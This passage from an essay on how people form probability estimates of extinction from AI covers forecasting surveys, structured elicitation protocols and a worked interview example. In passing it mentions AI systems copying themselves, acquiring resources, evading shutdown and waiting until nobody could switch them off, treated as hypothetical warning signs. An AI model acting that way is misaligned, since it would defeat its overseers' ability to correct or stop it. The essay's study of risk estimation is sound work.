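The *signal variance* measures how far the reader thinks a well-founded estimate might be from their own. The *elicitation variance* measures how far errors usually push the stated number away from a well-founded one. The reader's own estimate gets the rest of the weight. If the weight is 0.2, the new log odds are

0.8 × (−4.00) + 0.2 × (−1.69) ≈ −3.54

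which is a chance of about 1 in 3,500. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table.

| Weight | After hearing 2% | After hearing 1 in 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 700 | 1 in 550,000 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 6 million |
| 1 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million |

With a weight of 0.2, the pollster's choice of format matters much less. The two stated numbers differ by a factor of 600,000, but the reader's conclusions differ by a factor of only about 14.

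Giving a newly formed number little weight means staying close to the starting estimate, whether that was high or low. A reader who started at 10% and gave the respondent's 2% a weight of 0.2 would end up at about 7.3% by averaging the log odds.

Existing surveys give a rough estimate of both variances. For the signal variance, we can use the disagreement among the XPT's AI experts. The middle half of their estimates runs from 0.25% to 12%, or about 1.7 orders of magnitude, which implies a variance of about 1.7 if the estimates follow a bell curve. For the elicitation variance, we can use the gap between the public's answers in the two formats. If a well-founded answer were halfway between them, each would be off by about 2.9 orders of magnitude, for a variance of about 8.4. The weight is then 1.7 / (1.7 + 8.4), or about 0.17.

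Someone whose answers varied by only half an order of magnitude across formats and occasions would have an elicitation variance of 0.25 and a weight of about 0.87. If that person said 2%, the reader's estimate would move from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100.

Both inputs are crude, because the experts' disagreement includes some noise and the gap between two medians may be larger than the typical respondent's change. Asking the same person twice would measure random error better, though not bias.

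The formula also fails when people make the same mistake. Suppose 100 members of the public all say about 2%. If their errors were independent, averaging their answers would cut the elicitation variance from 8.4 to 0.084, and the weight would rise from 0.17 to about 0.95. But if most of the error comes from the percentage format, averaging can't remove it, because all 100 people share it. If shared error accounts for 8 of the 8.4 in variance, the weight stays at about 0.17 however many people the pollster asks.

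Experts can share errors too. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who already think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that future forecasters may start from the XPT's published medians. Similarly, one more percentage adds very little for a reader whose own estimate comes from the same surveys. The formula also assumes that errors are as likely to be too high as too low. If a format is known to push answers upwards, the reader should correct for that before applying any weight.

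### What the number is for

The weighting rule is for readers who want to know how dangerous AI is, and it doesn't matter to them whether the respondent believed the number last week. A careful forecaster who had never considered the question but spends a day on it may deserve far more weight than someone who has repeated "99%" for years.

A reader who wants to know about the respondents should instead give more weight to the second person's "99%" than to the forecaster's number. The "99%" is good evidence of what the second person believes, and perhaps of how they will vote, even if it's worthless as an estimate of the risk. The forecaster's number shows what they think now, so a journalist would be wrong to write that they had "long feared" a catastrophe. When a number was formed matters only for this purpose. A poll of newly formed answers can't show what the public believed before the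 poll, although it may predict fairly well what people will tell the next pollster who asks in the same way.

People also use their own numbers to make decisions, and a newly formed number may be the only one they have. Slovic describes a proposal that surveys about the value of nature should openly help people build an answer, with designers acting as "architects" rather than "archaeologists". Someone deciding whether to leave their job to work on AI safety could build their estimate of the risk in the same way, by trying a different format, working out what the number implies for next year, and looking for beliefs that conflict with it.

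How much effort to put into refining a new estimate depends on whether the result could change a decision. Suppose an engineer would change jobs only if the risk of AI catastrophe were above 1 in 1,000. If they say 2% in one question format and 0.5% in another, both answers are above that threshold, so they can change jobs without settling which is right. If they say 2% in one and 1 in 30 million in the other, only the first is above it, so they have good reason to keep working on the estimate before they resign.

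## Build a number by structured elicitation

Engineers and doctors often need probabilities for events with no historical record, and a single survey question is a poor way to get them. In *structured elicitation*, an interviewer trains the person, goes through the evidence with them, asks for the same judgement in several ways and lets them revise it. Someone who has put the risk from AI at 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in another could go through the same process. The credence they end up with might be one they had all along or one the interview helped them form.

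### Knowledge without a ready-made number

The statistician Robert Winkler argued in 1967 that eliciting a *prior distribution* from an expert creates the distribution rather than uncovering one the expert already had. A prior distribution is the set of probabilities the expert gives to the possible values of an unknown quantity before seeing new data. Experts have knowledge that is hard to put into numbers without careful thought, and good questions help them do so. Two techniques may produce different distributions from the same expert, because each leads the expert to see the problem differently.

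On this view, we can't sensibly ask which format measured a person's credence correctly, but we can still ask which one helped the person make better use of what they knew.

Phillips (1970), in *The 'true probability' problem*, went further and urged scientists to discard the idea of a true probability. Phillips saw a stated number as a feeling of uncertainty translated into a numerical response, so it can't be wrong. But people can translate the feeling badly, whether or not a true probability exists. Someone might type 1%, for example, because it looks like the bottom of the scale.

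*Belief Assessment*, an article in *Management Science*, divides elicitation into two steps, forming a belief, which takes both reasoning and judgement, and assigning it a probability, which takes only judgement. It finds that analysts had put much less effort into helping people with the first step. The bus driver who first heard of extinction from AI in an online survey had to do both steps in a few seconds.

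The statistician Anthony O'Hagan has spent decades developing elicitation methods. In *Uncertain Judgements*, O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues (2006) ask whether people really have "ready-formed beliefs waiting to be extracted", and describe the aim of elicitation as constructing a distribution that properly represents an expert's knowledge. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) defends the practice by arguing that every part of science involves subjective judgement, so scientists should make their judgements carefully, guard against known biases and record how they reached them. Experts don't need to have numbers in mind beforehand to do this, but they do need to know something that bears on the question.

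*How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, by Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, shows how much two cancer specialists in the Netherlands could build from their knowledge. The researchers needed about a thousand probabilities for a computer model of cancer of the oesophagus, such as the chance that a short tumour of a certain shape has grown to a certain depth. The usual methods of eliciting them failed. When the researchers asked how many out of 100 such patients would have a feature, the doctors couldn't picture 100 patients with such a rare disease. Imaginary lotteries were slow and sometimes distasteful. When the doctors marked probabilities on a bare line from 0 to 1, they tended to space the marks to look nice.

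The researchers then described each case in words, next to a scale marked with both numbers and phrases such as "improbable". The doctors now gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour. They almost certainly didn't hold a thousand credences beforehand, but they had treated many patients and knew how tumours grow. The less sure they were, the more they thought in words. But they used "improbable" for chances of 5% or less, while the scale put it near 15%.

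People who estimate the risk of extinction from AI have much less to build on than the forester in an example from O'Hagan and colleagues, who predicts how well a tree species will grow on new land. The forester knows how the species has grown elsewhere and can adjust for the soil and altitude. Careful questions can bring out what a person knows about AI, but they can't supply a comparable record.

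### The main protocols

O'Hagan compares three protocols that the European Food Safety Authority recommends for groups of experts. In the *Sheffield* protocol, which O'Hagan helped to develop, the experts meet:

1. A facilitator recruits four to eight experts and puts the main evidence into a dossier, so that they don't rely only on whatever they remember best.
2. The experts do a practice exercise and agree on an exact definition of the quantity.
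3. Each expert privately writes down a lowest and a highest plausible value. The facilitator asks them to imagine hearing that the true value lies just outside this range. If they would believe it, the range is too narrow.
4. Each expert names a median, which they think the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and then divides each half into two equally likely parts.
5. The facilitator reveals everyone's answers, and the experts explain their differences.
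6. The group agrees on what a rational impartial observer, nicknamed RIO, would believe after hearing the discussion.

The experts aren't asked for a range they are 95% sure of, because few people can tell 95% from "almost certain". O'Hagan asked people on a training course how long a taxi ride to Heathrow Airport might take. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident the ride wouldn't exceed, while others first gave a time they were "almost sure" it wouldn't exceed. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes.

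The final distribution may not match what any of the experts believes. At a 2014 workshop on long-term illness among people over 85, five experts agreed on a 20% chance that the rate would rise by more than 4% by 2035. Only one of the five had privately put that chance below 25%. O'Hagan says the group had reasons but failed to record them. The protocol rests on the assumption that experts can set aside their own views and judge how persuasive an outsider would find each argument. If a panel agreed in this way on 2% for extinction from AI, the figure would represent RIO's view, and we would need the members' private answers to learn what they thought.

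In *Cooke's* protocol, the experts don't have to agree. They also answer "seed" questions whose answers the organisers know, and those who do well on these count for more. Each expert usually gives three values for a quantity, which they think it has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If they are well calibrated, the truth should fall into the four resulting intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Suppose that an expert answers 20 seed questions and the truth falls into each interval five times. Cooke's measure of the mismatch is

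2 × 20 × [2 × 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.45)] ≈ 20.4

A well-calibrated expert would do this badly by chance only about once in 7,000 times, so this expert gets almost no weight. Among experts who pass, those who gave narrower ranges get more weight.

Weighting people's estimates by how well they answer seed questions, whose answers are already known, makes sense only if people who do well on those questions also do well on the real one. Tests have shown that the weighting beats a simple average, but they checked it against other seed questions. No seed questions closely resemble the question of extinction from AI.

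*Delphi* is a protocol for experts who don't meet. They answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and answer again, for two or more rounds. *IDEA* is a two-round version with a moderated discussion between rounds. Anonymity prevents a senior expert from dominating, but the organisers have to trust that people understand the task. The European Food Safety Authority's first attempt at this kind of Delphi failed because the experts had not read or not understood the emailed instructions. Finally, the organisers average the answers, which can produce a figure that nobody holds. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 25%, the average is about 12.6%.

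All three protocols were designed mainly for quantities, such as a rate of illness. AI either will or won't wipe out humanity by 2100, so an interviewer would ask for a single probability instead of a median and quartiles. The interviewer can still use the exact definition, the dossier, the private first answer and the chance to revise.

### Four months of argument

The XPT applied some of these ideas to existential risk on a large scale. Its 169 participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Next they joined mixed teams, and finally each team read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded participants for the accuracy of their own forecasts and for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

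| Median for extinction from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |

The experts' median halved, but the gap between the groups shrank only from a factor of 12 to a factor of about 8, and both medians moved down. If the groups had been persuading each other, the superforecasters' median should have moved up. Some individuals may also have changed their minds a great deal in opposite directions, which the medians would not show.

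Firm credences would explain why the groups moved so little. Participants may have thought the matter through years earlier and heard nothing new. If so, their numbers should also stay about the same when the question is asked in a different format. Nobody had tested this on them when Karger described the tournament in 2024.

Participants may instead have kept their first answers because they had already committed to them. Everyone wrote down a number alone, before any discussion, and then had months to defend it. A number someone made up in June could look like a settled conviction by October. To test this, organisers could have a random half of the participants discuss the arguments before giving any number. If that half moved towards agreement and the others didn't, early commitment would be part of the reason.

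Loyalty to a group or cause could have the same effect. Karger and colleagues report that people who were very worried about AI gave especially extreme long-term forecasts, but not short-term ones, and overestimated how worried others would be. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. This fits the data, but so does a sincere belief that AI will be safe for ten years and very dangerous after that. Private interviews by someone outside both camps would help, because people would have less reason to defend their side.

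Participants also varied in effort. One later complained about forecasters who rated an event as more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Such an answer can't be a considered credence, and an interviewer would have caught it.

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed even more. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says the worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25%, while the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and most came to understand the other side's arguments, but the two groups' estimates barely converged.

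Both groups also thought that AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried). The sceptics saw a 30% chance of a wider set of AI disasters over the next 1,000 years, not far below the worried group's 40%. Their answers changed with the outcome and the date, as they should if people have a view of how events will unfold and aren't just writing a tiny number whenever AI danger comes up. This is evidence that the sceptics had more to go on than a phrase like "very unlikely", although it doesn't show that they had settled on 0.1% rather than 1%.

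The Institute has since started a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same group of experts repeatedly. If the organisers repeat their questions about catastrophe and track each person's answers, they could see who changes their number in response to news and who changes it for no apparent reason.

### Asking what would change someone's mind

Asking people what would change their number is another way to find out what it is based on. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each first gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability significantly. A *conditional tree* is a diagram of such events that shows the probability of each branch and the probability of extinction if that branch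 occurs.

The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view. A question scored highly if the forecaster expected to learn a lot from it, so a shocking event that was almost certain not to happen would score low. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. One of the best was whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's lives in some country, for example by preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

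Trees also reveal contradictions. Let U be extinction from AI and C an earlier warning sign. Then

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

In the study of 22 people, the warning sign that would have moved the worried group most was an independent finding that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. For a person with these figures, futures with the warning contribute 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, to the estimate. The other 0.09 percentage points must come from futures without it, so if 2030 passes with no warning, the estimate should drop slightly, to about 0.091%. If the same person said the warning would raise their estimate to 20%, they would contradict themselves, because 0.01 × 0.20 is 0.2%, twice their total estimate.

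Conditional answers can be as improvised as any others. The eight superforecasters gave theirs very quickly, which McCaslin and colleagues list as a limitation of the study. The interviewers also asked for the probability of extinction first, so people may have chosen warning signs to fit the number they had just given. But a forecaster who gives a conditional answer is also predicting how much their own estimate will change, and researchers can check that prediction if the event happens.

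### A procedure for one person

An interviewer could combine these methods to question one person about AI catastrophe. Suppose the person is a librarian who has read about AI for a few years but has never estimated the probability of a catastrophe. The interviewer starts with a practice round on rare events of known probability. Karger and colleagues recommended this kind of training in 2022 for judging chances below 1%.

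The interviewer first fixes the outcome, using the XPT's definition of extinction from AI by 2100, and tests the definition with examples. The librarian at first counts a world where AI runs everything and people live in comfort as extinction, then sees that it doesn't qualify. If someone still changes their mind about such cases after several examples, the definition has failed.

Next, before anyone mentions a probability, the interviewer asks the person to compare the likelihood of AI catastrophe with that of other events. Runs of heads on a fair coin work well because nobody needs to know any statistics about them, and the interviewer can add a few everyday risks. The librarian thinks extinction from AI is less likely than four heads in a row (1 in 16) and more likely than fourteen (1 in 16,384), but can't rank it against seven or ten. Signs of failure would include circular rankings and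 a person who always chooses the rarest event on offer.

The interviewer then asks for the number in two formats, with unrelated questions in between. The librarian says 3%, and later "1 in 2,000". Both answers fit the comparisons, although they differ by a factor of 60. An answer of 1 in 30 million would not have fitted, because it is far below the probability of fourteen heads. It would have suggested that the number came from the format.

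After that, the interviewer divides the outcome in two different ways. One is a list of routes, any of which would be enough. The librarian gives 0.5% to deliberate misuse, 1% to loss of control and 0.2% to anything else, for a total of 1.7%. The other is a chain of steps that must all happen. The librarian gives a 60% chance that AI capable of killing everyone will exist by 2100, a 10% chance that it will then try or that someone will use it to try, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed:

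0.60 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.003, or 0.3%

The procedure uses both lists of routes and chains of steps because lists often raise people's estimates and chains often lower them. It is a bad sign if someone gives each item on a list about the same share, whatever the items are. O'Hagan saw a mild version of this when he asked people how many medals China would win at the next Olympics. On average, they gave "fewer than 60" a 7.7% chance when it was one category and a total of 10.4% when it was split into two.

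Related questions should also be spaced apart, because someone who sees them together can make the answers add up without believing any of them. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) studied people who judged linked statements, such as whether the first man on the moon was Neil Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin, or either of them. Giving more weight to people whose answers were consistent made the group more accurate, but this worked less well when the questions made consistency too easy.

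The interviewer now shows the librarian all four answers on a common scale:

| Question | Answer | Extinctions in 10,000 futures |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 3% | 300 |
| "1 in X" | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| Three routes, added | 1.7% | 170 |
| Three steps, multiplied | 0.3% | 30 |

Software could resolve some conflicts automatically. Collins and colleagues use a method that finds the nearest set of numbers consistent with the laws of probability. If someone gives extinction 3% from AI alone, 1% from other causes and 2.5% from any cause, the first two add up to 1.5 points more than the third. The smallest correction takes half a point from each of the first two and adds half a point to the third, giving 2.5%, 0.5% and 3%. The corrected set has a lower squared error than the original whatever happens. But the person never thought of those numbers and may not believe them. If the aim is to learn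 what the librarian thinks, the librarian should make the changes.

The librarian looks at the table and decides that 3% was just the smallest percentage that seemed worth writing, and that 2,000 just sounded like a big number. When adding up the routes, the librarian had forgotten that AI this capable might never exist, and now cuts the total to 0.8%. In the chain, the librarian had assumed that somebody would switch the system off, but a system that clever might wait until nobody could. Raising the last step from 5% to 15% brings the product up to 0.9%. The librarian settles on about 1 in 120 and says that anything from 0.3% to 2% would be reasonable.

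The reasons matter more than the agreement. If the librarian had picked a number halfway between the others, or kept glancing at the interviewer for approval, the agreement would mean very little. Some people will find no reason to prefer one answer to another, and the interviewer should then record the whole range and stop, because pressing for a single figure would hide the uncertainty. The remaining spread can help a reader decide how much weight to give the number.

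Six weeks later, a different interviewer repeats the comparisons without mentioning the earlier figures. The librarian now ranks extinction from AI as less likely than six heads in a row and more likely than nine, which is between 1 in 512 and 1 in 64. The earlier figure of 1 in 120 falls inside that range. If the librarian had gone back to 3% and 1 in 2,000, the first interview would have produced a number but no lasting belief. Reciting "1 in 120" while ranking extinction as more likely than six heads would also be a failure, because it would show that the librarian remembered the figure without understanding it.

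### Did the interview find the number or make it?

The librarian's first comparisons covered a range of about 1,000 to 1, and the later ones a range of 8 to 1. The librarian may have held the narrower view from the start, but the first questions didn't bring it out, or may have begun with only the wide range and worked out the rest during the interview.

One test would have two teams question the same people several weeks apart, using different protocols, with half of the people starting with each protocol. If the librarian reached 1 in 120 with one team and 1 in 100 with the other, while other people reached different numbers from the librarian's both times, the result would depend on the librarian rather than on the method. If the librarian's two results differed by a factor of 100, much of the number would come from at least one of the protocols. O'Hagan says that nobody yet knows which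 of the leading protocols represents experts' beliefs most accurately. An experiment to find out would need many real experts, randomly assigned to protocols and answering many questions in their own fields.

Researchers could also vary the starting point. O'Hagan asked people on ten training courses for the probabilities that more than 8 million and more than 2 million Muslims lived in England and Wales in 2011. Those who heard the larger number first gave higher probabilities to both, on average. For AI, half of the respondents could begin by comparing the chance of extinction with the chance of four heads in a row, and the other half with the chance of fourteen. If the two groups' answers still differed after all the revisions, part of the final number would have come from the first question.

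It would help to test elicitation protocols where researchers know what participants have learned. *Supplementary material 2*, a plan for experiments on elicitation in healthcare, describes such a test. Participants learn about a treatment only from simulated patients, so their beliefs should depend on those data alone, and researchers can compare the probabilities participants state with the ones the data imply. If a protocol distorts beliefs about simulated patients, it is unlikely to do better with beliefs about AI. Passing the test would show that a protocol can capture what people have learned from plentiful data, but not how well it works when they have only scattered arguments about the future.

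Agreement between protocols doesn't prove that the librarian held a credence before the first interview. The librarian could have worked out roughly the same estimate both times from the same reading and reasons, just as someone can work out 17 × 23 twice and get the same answer.

An interviewer can also check whether the number lasts and affects what the librarian does. The librarian might turn down a pension plan that pays out only after 2080, or a warning sign might increase the librarian's worry by about as much as predicted. Either would suggest that 1 in 120 is now a real credence. But a number made up in the interview could have the same effects, so these effects can't show whether the librarian held that credence beforehand.

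To learn what people believed before the interview, researchers need evidence from that time. They could recruit people for a general study of news and ask how surprising they would find various headlines, a few of them about AI. Months later, a separate team would interview the same people to elicit their numbers. If people's final numbers matched their earlier surprise better than their first quick percentages did, the interviews would have brought out something that was already there. Surprise is an imprecise measure, though. Someone who would have been astonished by an escaped AI system at the time of the first study probably didn't put the risk at 20%, but could have put it at 1 in 120 or 1 in 1,000.
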